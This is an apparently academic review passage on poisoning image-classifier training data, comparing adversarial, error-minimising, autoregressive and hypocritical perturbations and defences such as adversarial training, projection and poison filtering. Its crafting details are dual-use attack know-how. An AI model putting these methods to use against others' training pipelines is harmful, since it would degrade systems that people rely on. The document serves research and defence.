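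With 75 of the 5,000 images in a class altered, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and accuracy on ordinary test images didn't noticeably change. The network's loss on the altered images supports the explanation. Throughout training, it was low when the trigger was present and high when Turner and colleagues removed it.

The perturbation does more than hide the content. Turner and colleagues also tried random noise in its place. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot made it fail. They suggest that when an image has hardly any content left, the network can classify it using only a weak connection between the trigger and the label, which is then too weak to change the prediction when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a connection strong enough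 to outweigh it.

Huang and colleagues found something similar when they used their shared noise patterns as triggers. Adversarial patterns worked more than 75% of the time when added to 20% of the training data. Random and error-minimising patterns had to be added to at least 80% of the data to work as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial images are hard to classify, so the network relies more on the added pattern.

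When Turner and colleagues altered every training image of a class, the backdoor made the class unlearnable: the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every unaltered test image of that class.

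## Must the perturbation contain real class features?

The second and third views differ on what the perturbation must contain. The feature account requires features of a real class, while the shortcut account requires only an easily learned pattern that goes with the label.

If the feature account is right, a poisoned network has learned much about the real classes but attached it to the wrong labels. Patterns made without looking at any picture should then fail as poisons, and so should perturbations that affect only one network. If the shortcut account is right, such made-up patterns should work, and by the end of training the network should have few features that help it classify clean pictures. Both accounts could be correct, each for a different kind of poison.

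### Retraining only the last layer

If a poisoned network has learned cat features but associates them with "dog", training a new last layer on some clean, correctly labelled pictures can correct the association. This helps little if the network has learned only a pattern that clean pictures lack, because the new layer then has few useful features to connect to the correct labels.

The earlier two-input model behaves the same way. When the attacker reverses a natural feature, the model's score on clean data is −y, so multiplying the score by −1 corrects every prediction. When the attacker adds a shortcut instead, the score on clean data is always zero, so multiplying it by a constant can't correct the predictions.

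Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, ran this test on eleven altered versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 60 passes through the data and saved a copy after every pass. In each copy, they replaced the last layer and trained only the new one on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. For comparison, they did the same with a network with random starting weights.

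| Training images | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Adversarial examples, with one target class for each class | 69.99% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent attack | 57.12% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 39.56% |
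| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 34.09% |

Before retraining, the network trained on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 7.96% on clean images, and the one trained on separate error-minimising noise had 24.56%. With retraining, the first network gained 62 percentage points and ended 34 points above the random network, while the second ended less than four points above it. This suggests that adversarial examples leave a network with useful features but wrong connections, whereas error-minimising noise largely prevents it from acquiring, or keeping, useful features.

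The contrast is even larger on house numbers, where retraining gave 87.06% accuracy after adversarial examples and 26.76% after error-minimising noise, against 32.05% for random weights. It also appeared in three other architectures, although a vision transformer, whose design is quite different, retained more accuracy than the others. With error-minimising noise it reached 49.57%, about 12 points above its random-weights baseline.

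A network can score high in this test even if the perturbations contain no real features. The network trained on random patterns, which contain none, reached 66.79%. With random or autoregressive patterns, the network learned from the pictures during the first few passes and then lost most of what it had learned, so its best score came early in training. With adversarial examples and the neural tangent attack, the representation became more useful as training went on, and the network trained on adversarial examples still scored nearly 70% at the end. How the score changes during training therefore distinguishes the two mechanisms better than the highest score does.

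Even the rising curve may come partly from useful features the network learned from the dog itself, since an adversarial perturbation leaves the dog visible and its label correct. The test doesn't separate these features from those in the perturbation. It also doesn't offer a practical way to use poisoned data, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy by training a network on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone.

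Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that every poisoned network learned something useful, because its loss after retraining was always lower than the random network's. The random network's accuracy was well above chance, but its loss was 2.379, which is worse than the 2.303 from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Its new last layer must therefore have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong classes. A poisoned network's lower loss may only mean that it was less overconfident.

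### Patterns made without any pictures

The random class patterns and Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise show that a perturbation can ruin a network without containing real class features. In both cases a linear model could identify the class from the pattern, which left open whether a perturbation needs this property to work. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, made patterns that have neither real class features nor this property.

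In an autoregressive sequence, each number is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers before it. Suppose the rule for one class is to double the last number and subtract the one before it. Starting from 1 and 3, the rule gives 5, 7 and 9. Starting from 2 and −1, it gives −4, −7 and −10. The sequences have no numbers in common, but one small filter can recognise both, because doubling the middle of any three neighbouring numbers and subtracting the outer two always gives zero. For a sequence made with another rule, the result is generally not zero.

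For images, the rule computes one pixel value in a three-by-three window from the other eight. The procedure fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, slides the window across the picture to compute the rest, and then discards the random border. Each class has its own rule for each colour channel, with random weights that add up to one. The procedure rejects any new rule that is too similar to earlier ones. Every image gets a new random start, so two pictures of dogs have different perturbations that follow the same rules. The attacker doesn't need a model to craft the perturbations or access to the other images, and the same rules worked on three data sets with ten classes each.

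A linear classifier does badly on such patterns. If a sequence obeys the rule, so does the sequence with all its signs reversed, and random starts make the two equally likely. A weighted sum that is positive for one is negative for the other, so it can't place both on the same side of zero. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture, can respond to the size of a filter's output regardless of its sign. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand so that it classified the patterns perfectly.

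Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) measured how well a linear model could fit the perturbations from each altered data set. The model fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images and nearly all of the perturbations from every other altered data set. Adding the autoregressive perturbations to the images didn't make the images any easier for a linear model to fit. Even so, a ResNet-18 trained on these altered images classified only 13.77% of clean images correctly.

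When Liu and colleagues added autoregressive perturbations from random training images to clean test images, the network predicted the perturbation's class 99.52% of the time, which shows that it had learned the patterns. Indiscriminate poisoning therefore does not require real class features. The pattern only has to be simple for the kind of network that will train on it.

These autoregressive patterns, which linear models can't learn, also count against the proposal by Liu and colleagues that unlearnable data make a network behave like a linear model. Liu and colleagues measure this behavior by the accuracy a network loses under attack. With half of the training images altered and an attack of one brightness level, autoregressive patterns increased that loss by 25.15 points, while perturbations designed with a linear classifier increased it by 16.40 points.

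### Adversarial examples that teach nothing general

Some adversarial examples contain no features that another network can use, which is a problem for the feature account. Nakkiran built such examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Each step of his attack combines two gradients. One makes the attacked network favour the target class, and the other makes a group of separately trained networks keep the original class. The finished image fools the attacked network and hardly any other.

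Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of example. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, trained new networks, and tested them on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images, labelled with the target class | Random targets | Next class as target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial examples | 62.0% | 33.4% |
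| Adversarial examples built not to transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The new networks trained on standard adversarial examples learned real classes from pictures that look mislabelled, as Ilyas and colleagues had found, but those trained on Nakkiran's examples did no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and reply that they never claimed non-robust features explain every adversarial example.

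The leakage of robust features that Goh measured may explain part of the 62.0% with random targets. It less easily explains the 33.4% with the next class as target, where the visible objects point to the wrong class.

An appendix experiment by Fowl and colleagues shows how much class information a perturbation can contain. They perturbed all the images of each class towards one other class, relabelled them as that other class, and then removed every cat image. A network trained on the rest could still classify clean cat images, although its training data contained cat features only in perturbations added to images of other classes. Leakage may have helped, because no cat images with a wrong label remained to counteract it.

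### Measuring how much a perturbation relies on shared features

Nakkiran made his examples on purpose, which leaves open how common they are among ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs and measure how far any given example resembles them. They train four more networks with the same design and training procedure as the attacked one, but different random starting weights, and average the four predictions. For an original image x and its adversarial version x′, the measure is

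J = JS(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) / r

Here f̄ is the averaged prediction, a list of class probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two such lists, which is zero when they are identical. The divisor r is the average distance between the predictions for a clean image of the original class and one of the target class. If J is near 1, the perturbation changed the other networks' predictions about as much as replacing the picture with one of the target class would. If J is near 0, their predictions hardly changed, and the attack exploited something peculiar to one network.

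To validate the measure, Crawford and colleagues applied the training augmentations (flips, crops, small rotations and slight colour changes) to adversarial examples. A network trained with these augmentations should rely on features that survive them. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, standard adversarial examples were still classified as the target class 95.1% of the time after augmentation and returned to the original class 4.5% of the time. Examples built not to transfer returned to the original class 85.7% of the time.

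They then measured successful attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful examples with J below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Share with J below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Share with J below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy of the attacked network | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

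Most successful examples were close to bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual budget for poisoning. On house numbers, the share fell more slowly as the budget grew, with 10.3% of examples still below 0.10 at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, but an attacker using the usual method and budget mostly gets examples that affect other networks too.

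The same paper estimates how large a perturbation must be to manipulate shared features. The average was 0.013 per input value, or 3.3 brightness levels, for the normally trained network, and 0.051, or 13 levels, for an adversarially trained one. The second figure is well above the usual eight levels. This fits a result from Fowl and colleagues, whose poison did little damage when they computed it on an adversarially trained network with a budget of eight levels. Networks trained on that poison still classified between 78% and 86% of clean images correctly.

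Error-minimising noise doesn't have this limitation. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) computes it with an adversarially trained network and the same budget, and a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data reached only 26.86% accuracy in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests. The procedures differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if adversarial poison depends on fragile class features and error-minimising noise does not.

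Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, affects the two kinds of example differently. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of examples with J below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255, but did not change the size of perturbation needed to manipulate shared features. This difference suggests that bugs and features are separate weaknesses.

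The measure relies on the assumption that networks trained from different random weights end up with similar decision boundaries because they learned the same features of the data. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for architectures and data sets where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think that bugs and features lie on a continuous scale, so any threshold between them is partly arbitrary, and that some class features may get into examples built to avoid them.

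The four comparison networks also have the same design as the attacked one, so a flaw that comes from the design and has nothing to do with real classes would appear in all of them, and the measure would count it as a feature. Learning from relabelled examples tests class content more directly, but it confirms the measure only for the two extremes, standard examples and those built not to transfer, and doesn't show what a J of 0.3 means.

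### Why 20 steps looked harmless and 250 did not

Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues got conflicting results when they used adversarial examples as training data, and the conflict still needs an explanation. Both groups computed the noise on a trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, but Huang's 20-step noise barely harmed training, while Fowl's 250-step noise ruined it.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps but did not test this explanation. The available measurements, all on CIFAR-10, let us compare it with other possible causes. The perturbation budget was 8/255 unless the table gives another.

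| What varied | Accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean images |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1 step: 76.35%; 50: 16.53%; 100: 9.87%; 250: 6.25% |
| Targets, budget 4/255 | Untargeted: 40.14%; one target per class: 23.79% |
| Targets, budget 8/255 | Untargeted: 6.25%; one target per class: 7.25% |
| Augmentation while computing the poison, with another optimiser | Without: 6.96%; with: 6.17% |
| Flips and crops in the victim's training | Without: 35.90%; with: 19.11% |
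| Architecture of the crafting model | Between 6.25% and 18.53% |

The row on the victim's training comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Fowl and colleagues. The number of steps clearly matters. A few steps are usually enough to change a prediction at this budget, so the extra steps presumably strengthen the foreign features after the image has crossed the boundary. But the number of steps doesn't fully explain the conflict. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a single step of the fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy to 76.35%, from 94.56% with clean training. Twenty steps should do more damage, yet Huang and colleagues saw almost no damage.

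Augmentation is an unlikely explanation. Including it while computing the poison made less than a point of difference. Leaving it out of the victim's training weakened the poison, but accuracy was still only 35.90%. The rest of the training set-up has some influence. Using one target per class, with flips and crops, Liu and colleagues measured 19.11% accuracy, while Fowl and colleagues measured 7.25% for the same kind of attack. That difference is also too small to turn a very effective poison into a harmless one.

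The choice of targets is a better candidate. An untargeted attack moves each image to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so the features it adds from other classes may not consistently accompany any one label. Fowl and colleagues found that the effectiveness of untargeted poisons varied a lot with the perturbation's random starting point, and they report figures from one of their more effective sets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, untargeted poison left accuracy at 36.63%, while poison with one target per class reduced it to 1.45%.

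The experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues used the next class as the target provides an independent check, although they didn't design it as a poisoning test. Shifting each label in their training set back by one restores the original labels and turns the set into clean-label poison. Renaming the labels consistently changes only the names a network gives the classes. Their network gave the shifted class for 16.2% of clean images, so with the original labels it would have classified 16.2% correctly. Adversarial examples with consistent targets therefore also ruined a network's accuracy in a second laboratory, with a smaller total perturbation than 8/255 allows.

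Huang and colleagues probably got their result because they used few steps and their untargeted noise happened to be weak. The result doesn't show that adversarial examples are harmless as training data.

### Experiments that would settle the rest

One could test this explanation by computing poisons with 1, 20, 50 and 250 steps, both untargeted and with one target per class, from several random starting points, and training an identical victim on each. If untargeted poisons with 20 steps ranged from harmless to severe while targeted ones were always severe, the choice of targets would be the main cause. Measuring J for each poison would also show whether the damage increases with the amount of shared features.

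It is also unclear whether adversarial examples that don't transfer can work as poison. On the feature account, they should do little harm when their labels are correct, because they contain nothing that another network would recognise as a class. On the shortcut account, they could still do harm if the perturbations for one class share a simple pattern.

Crawford and colleagues have nearly run this experiment. Their non-transferring examples that target the next class become clean-label poison under the same renaming, so the only remaining step is to count how often the trained network predicts the shifted class. They report that it predicted the correct class 7.8% of the time, but not how often it predicted the shifted class. In the control of Ilyas and colleagues, the network predicted the correct class at a similar rate, 5.8%, and the shifted class 65.5% of the time.

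If the shifted share were close to the accuracy of a network trained on clean images, non-transferring perturbations would be harmless, and the damage from ordinary adversarial poison would have to come from features that networks share. If the shifted share were close to 10%, the network would have learned a shortcut from perturbations without class features. One could confirm this by adding the same perturbations to clean test images and checking whether the network's predictions follow them.

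## Does defending against adversarial examples also protect the training data?

Adversarial training makes a model give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Clean-label poisoning alters training images only slightly, so a model that is robust around every altered image should also classify the originals correctly, even though it never sees them during training.

### The worst-case bound

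Lue Tao and co-authors made this argument in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). Suppose the attacker replaces each training image x with x + p, keeps its correct label y, and changes no input value by more than ε. The defender trains on the altered images. For each one, the defender lowers the highest loss that any further change δ of at most ε can cause. One of the allowed changes is δ = −p, which restores the original image, so

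max over allowed δ of L(θ; x + p + δ, y) ≥ L(θ; x, y)

The average training loss that the defender lowers is therefore an upper bound on the average loss on the clean images. This holds however the attacker chose p, even if p contains features of a real class.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. The perturbation must fit within the defence budget. The defender must find the worst δ for each image, but projected gradient descent is approximate and may miss −p. The adversarial loss must also end up low, because a high upper bound is no guarantee. Even then, the bound covers only the training images, so accuracy on new images still depends on how well the model generalises.

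The earlier example of six points on a line illustrates the last condition. Class A is at 0, 1 and 2, and class B is at 6, 7 and 8. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves the point at 6 to 5. A defender with the same budget accepts only boundaries at least 1 away from every point in the altered training set, so the boundary must lie between 3 and 4. Any boundary in that range classifies the six original points correctly, but a test input at 3.8 falls in class A if the boundary is at 3.9 and in class B if it is at 3.5. The bound therefore gives little protection against targeted poisoning, where the attacker cares about a single image outside the training set.

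### What adversarial training recovers

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images that they had turned into adversarial examples, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 and assigning one target class to each original class. A ResNet-18 trained normally on these images classified 7.25% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training on the same images raised accuracy to 83.01%, compared with 94.56% for normal training on clean data.

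Most of the remaining gap probably comes from adversarial training itself. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 87.16% when the training data was clean. Poisoning the data with adversarial examples lowered accuracy by less than two more percentage points.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Normal training | Adversarial training, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% |
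| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 85.32% |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 24.56% | 85.64% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77% | 84.09% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 86.36% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 11.77% |

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on larger data sets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% when it was adversarially trained on unpoisoned data. Training also takes longer, because the defender has to attack the model at every update. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used three attack steps per update, which requires roughly four times as many passes through the network as normal training.

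Adversarial training worked about equally well against adversarial examples, which contain features of real classes, and against random and autoregressive patterns, which contain none. Its success therefore can't show that poisoning exploits fragile class features. A failure against only one kind of perturbation would have helped decide between the feature and shortcut accounts, but the bound applies to both kinds.

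Adversarial training doesn't help against the one-pixel shortcut, in which the attacker changes the same pixel in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change. This is because the original images are then outside the region in which the defender looks for the worst case.

### Attacks designed against adversarial training

An attacker can also exceed the defence budget by a smaller amount. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* used noise from an adversarially trained network to try to ruin models that use adversarial training. According to the supplement to *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, this method needs a larger budget than the defender's. The supplement also describes an attack by Wang and colleagues that used a budget of 32/255 against defences of 8/255 and 16/255. Neither result contradicts the bound, which applies only when the defence budget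 is at least as large as the attacker's.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the robust unlearnable data with equal budgets of 8/255. Adversarial training reached 87.07% accuracy after they changed its settings, compared with 26.86% for normal training. They take this as evidence that such data sets are brittle. We would also expect this result from the bound.

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023), Wen and colleagues tried to lower accuracy without exceeding the defence budget. They used "entangled features", which are perturbations intended to make the classes harder to separate. This attack is compatible with the bound because the adversarial loss may stay high if the altered classes overlap. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues question part of the evidence because Wen and colleagues judged separability from two-dimensional plots, and perturbations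 that overlap in such a plot can still be linearly separable.

### Accurate but fragile

Developers use adversarial training to make models robust to adversarial examples, but earlier tests of it as a defence against poisoning measured only accuracy on clean images. Tao, Feng and colleagues also measured accuracy on adversarial examples in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022). They found a poisoning attack that lowers this accuracy while raising accuracy on clean images.

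They first studied a simple problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input value is robust, with an average equal to the label. Each of d other values is fragile, with an average of only η times the label. All the values have a standard deviation of σ. The best classifier for clean data gives the robust value a weight of 1 and each fragile value a weight of η.

Suppose d = 3,072, η = 1/32 and σ = 1/3. An attacker who can change every value by 1/16 at test time lowers the average score, multiplied by the label, from 4 to −2 or below. By Tao and colleagues' formula, the classifier's accuracy is then at most 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the robust value is 99.8% accurate under the same attack.

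Adversarial training normally finds this robust classifier. The defender trains on the worst case, in which each value's average shifts by 1/16 in whichever direction hurts the classifier. A fragile value averages only 1/32 in favour of the correct class, so with this shift it does more harm than good, and its best weight is zero.

An attacker with the same budget can alter the training data in two ways:

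- The attacker can shift every value by 1/16 towards the wrong class, as in an adversarial example. A fragile value then averages 1/32 in favour of the wrong class. This is still smaller than the 1/16 that the defender allows for, so the best weight is still zero and the defence works.
- The attacker can shift every value by 1/16 towards the correct class. A fragile value then averages 3/32 in favour of that class. The defender's worst case takes away 1/16 and leaves 1/32, which is the average in clean data. Adversarial training therefore produces the same fragile classifier as normal training on clean data.

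Tao and colleagues call the second kind of change hypocritical because it makes the data look easier to learn. Like error-minimising noise, it lowers the training loss. To compute it for images, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs with a small budget of 2/255, froze it, and then altered each training image in 100 steps to lower the model's loss on that image.

The supplement compares several poisons on CIFAR-10. The attacker and the defender both had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and every victim model was an adversarially trained ResNet-18. AutoAttack combines several strong test-time attacks.

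| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Adversarial examples | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Error-minimising noise | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 85.63% | 33.09% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 87.60% | 32.79% |

The figures in the last row are for a version with an extra crafting step that accounts for random transformations of the images. Without that step, the accuracies were 88.07% and 35.44%. The attack had the same effect on three other data sets. On images of house numbers, for example, accuracy on clean images rose from 93.95% to 96.06%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 35.43%.

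Robust unlearnable examples did almost as much damage to robustness as hypocritical perturbations, although they took about 1,350 minutes to compute instead of 36. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recovered 87.07% accuracy from such data, but this was accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show that the model was robust. A developer who checks only clean accuracy would see no sign of a problem, and would even see an improvement with hypocritical perturbations.

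To test whether the poisoned networks had learned fragile features, Tao and colleagues also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with random target classes. A new network trained on the relabelled images reached 56.77% accuracy on clean images when the perturbations came from the poisoned network, and 27.46% when they came from a network adversarially trained on clean data. The poisoned network had therefore learned many more fragile features that predict real classes, which is consistent with the simple model.

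### A larger defence budget

The defender can respond by training with twice the attacker's budget. One part of the budget is then enough to undo the perturbation p, and the other part covers changes at test time:

max over δ up to 2ε of L(θ; x + p + δ, y) ≥ max over δ up to ε of L(θ; x + δ, y)

On the line, suppose an attacker with a budget of 1 moves the nearest points apart, from 2 to 1 and from 6 to 7. A defender with a budget of 1 may accept any boundary between 2 and 6. Any such boundary leaves the original points on the correct side or exactly on the boundary, but if it is at 2.1, a change of just over 0.1 can move the point at 2 across it. If the defender's budget is 2, the boundary must be between 3 and 5, so every original point is at least 1 away from it.

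Tao and colleagues state that a budget of 2ε is enough to ensure robustness against changes of up to ε. But their proof only gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss on the original training images, and this bound helps only if training with the larger budget succeeds. In their simple model, a budget of ε + η is enough, which is 3/32 instead of 4/32 with the numbers above.

On CIFAR-10, the best defence budget for standard adversarial training on hypocritical data was 14/255. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 48.63%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.07% to 80.00%. The robust accuracy is slightly higher than the 46.99% from training on unaltered data, but that model had a defence budget of only 8/255. A fair test of whether any damage remains would use a budget of 14/255 for both models.

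The defender may also have to repeat a compute-intensive training run several times to find the right budget. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training with a large budget may require much more data.

### Can altered data make a model robust?

If altering training data can make a model less robust, it might also be able to make one more robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" data set so that ordinary training, without generating adversarial examples at each step, would produce a robust model.

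Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment this year. They paired each training image with a target image from the same training set. They changed the first image's pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as the target, then labelled it with the target's class. The calculation resembles feature collision, but without a term that keeps the image close to the original. An adversarially trained network doesn't respond much to faint patterns, so matching the target's representation changes the image visibly. The finished images look related to their new labels.

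They tested the resulting models on CIFAR-10 against 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Normal, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on robustified images gave the model some protection against small attacks, but almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. Earlier researchers had also found such models less robust than adversarially trained ones, and some suggested that robust features might not be enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues considered another explanation, that training on robustified images protects a model from attacks on fragile features but not from adversarial bugs, which are flaws specific to one network.

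Their measure J doesn't support the explanation based on bugs. At a budget of 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the model had a J below 0.10, so most of them changed features that separately trained networks shared. Crawford and colleagues then used this model to build a second robustified data set. Its images resembled their starting pictures, much like images made with a normally trained network, so the model had gone back to using fragile features.

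They conclude that a data set can't determine which features a network computes. A visible pattern such as an animal's outline also contains many faint regularities that predict its class, and normal training doesn't penalise a network for relying on them. They compared the second set of images by eye, but the J values support the same conclusion.

### Noise, blurring and denoising

Randomised smoothing is another defence against adversarial examples. The model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer, which a small change to the input can't easily alter. A defender can apply the same idea to training data by training many models on differently noised copies of the data and using their most common answer. This takes much more computation because each model must be trained separately.

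Adding random noise to the training images of a single model doesn't protect it from poisoning. Fowl and colleagues tried noise with the same size limit as their poison, and the model's accuracy was only 6.55%. The earlier calculation for a linear classifier suggests why: random noise hardly hides an aligned pattern of the same strength.

Other common treatments also failed. Blurring the images gave 11.94% accuracy, and blending pairs of images along with their labels gave 15.86%. Limiting the size of the training gradients and adding noise to them gave 24.61%.

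A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), who used diffusion models for this, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender needs a denoiser trained on reasonably clean pictures, and a perturbation that survives denoising can still do harm.

Adversarial training needs a different inner attack to deal with targeted poisoning. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), by some of the researchers who developed gradient matching, proposes one. The defender creates poisons during training and adds them to the training batches, so that the network becomes less sensitive to them. Ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs images to raise the current loss, may be enough against backdoors if the trigger is faint. Tao and colleagues' supplement cites a finding by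 Gao and colleagues that backdoor attacks fail when the defence budget is larger than the trigger.

### Finding and removing a simple pattern

Other defences use properties of the poisoned data set. If faint patterns in the images predict the label, even a very simple model will fit the training images unusually well. Zhu, Yu and Gao proposed detecting unlearnable data this way. The defender trains a small network and suspects poisoning if the network fits the data much better than it could fit natural photographs.

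Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a linear model to remove the added patterns, in a method they call orthogonal projection. The defender trains a linear classifier on the altered images for 20 passes. For CIFAR-10, this gives ten vectors of 3,072 weights, one for each class. If the classifier has learned the added patterns, its weights resemble them. The defender then removes from every image whatever lies along those ten vectors and trains a network on what remains.

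For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, with values (2, 1), and the direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The picture's component along this direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If all the training pictures have this component removed, they no longer vary along that direction, so a network trained on them can't use the pattern.

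| CIFAR-10 training images | Share that a linear model could fit | Accuracy on clean images after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | 90.16% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 100% | 90.37% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 100% | 87.99% |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 100% | 65.17% |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 77.2% | 25.83% |
| Adversarial examples | 62.4% | 14.74% |
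| Autoregressive patterns | 54.0% | 13.03% |
| Neural tangent attack | 31.5% | 82.21% |

The projection works best when a whole class shares one pattern. In that case, it recovers more accuracy than adversarial training and takes only a little longer than normal training. It also works against the one-pixel shortcut, reaching 87.94% accuracy, because the linear model's weights show which pixel was altered, however large the change.

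The projection fails against adversarial examples and autoregressive patterns. A linear model trained on those images learns weights similar to those of a model trained on clean images, so the projection removes ordinary picture content and leaves the perturbation. A linear detector would also miss the autoregressive images, although a small convolutional network can recognise the patterns. The projection recovers most of the accuracy lost to the neural tangent attack, even though that attack's images are the hardest for a linear model to fit.

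An attacker can defeat both defences by combining patterns. When the data contained both a one-pixel shortcut and error-minimising noise, accuracy was 12.22% with adversarial training and 39.43% with projection.

Projection also removes one dimension per class, which matters more when there are many classes. On clean CIFAR-100 images, projection lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%, while adversarial training lowered it to 59.23%.

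### Filtering out a few altered images

When an attacker alters only a small share of the images, the defender can look for the altered ones and train on the rest. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that feature collision places a poisoned image's representation among those of the target's class, even though the image is labeled as another class.

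The filter proposed by Peri and colleagues finds the k images whose representations are closest to each training image's and counts their labels. If the training image's label isn't the most common one, the filter removes the image. The poisons might be close enough together to make their shared label the most common, so Peri and colleagues recommend making k more than twice the number of poisons. The poisons then can't form a majority in any neighbourhood, and since the other neighbours usually belong to the target's class, that class's label is the most common.

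Peri and colleagues tested the filter on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, with k set to 5,000. It removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack failed. A filter that removed the images farthest from the centre of their class found only 395 of the poisons. They also report that their filter found more than 99% of the poisons from the polytope attack.

The filter did much worse in later tests in *SAGE*. With a budget of eight levels, it found on average only 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues had blended the target into their poison images and tested only sets of poisons that had already succeeded. In the *SAGE* tests, only 15% of feature-collision attacks worked even without a defense, so many of the poisons may never have come close to the target. The filter also found only 19 of 500 gradient-matching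 poisons, which don't need to be near the target.

*SAGE* proposes a filter that relies on a few images that an expert has already checked. In the standard setting for CIFAR-10, the defender has two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained separately on CIFAR-100 computes their representations, so 22 images are enough and the defender doesn't have to fit a new model to them. For each remaining image i, the filter estimates the probability of poisoning as

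ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar the representations of i and checked image j are, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The filter removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. With 20 clean images and two poisons, each poison must on average carry ten times as much weight as each clean image for this to happen.

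The next table gives the results for gradient matching with a budget of 16 levels. Meta-Sift discards the 1,000 images it ranks as least clean, and EPIC removes images whose training gradients are isolated from the rest.

| Defence | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed, of 50,000 | Successful attacks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| *SAGE* | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
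| Nearest-neighbour filter | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
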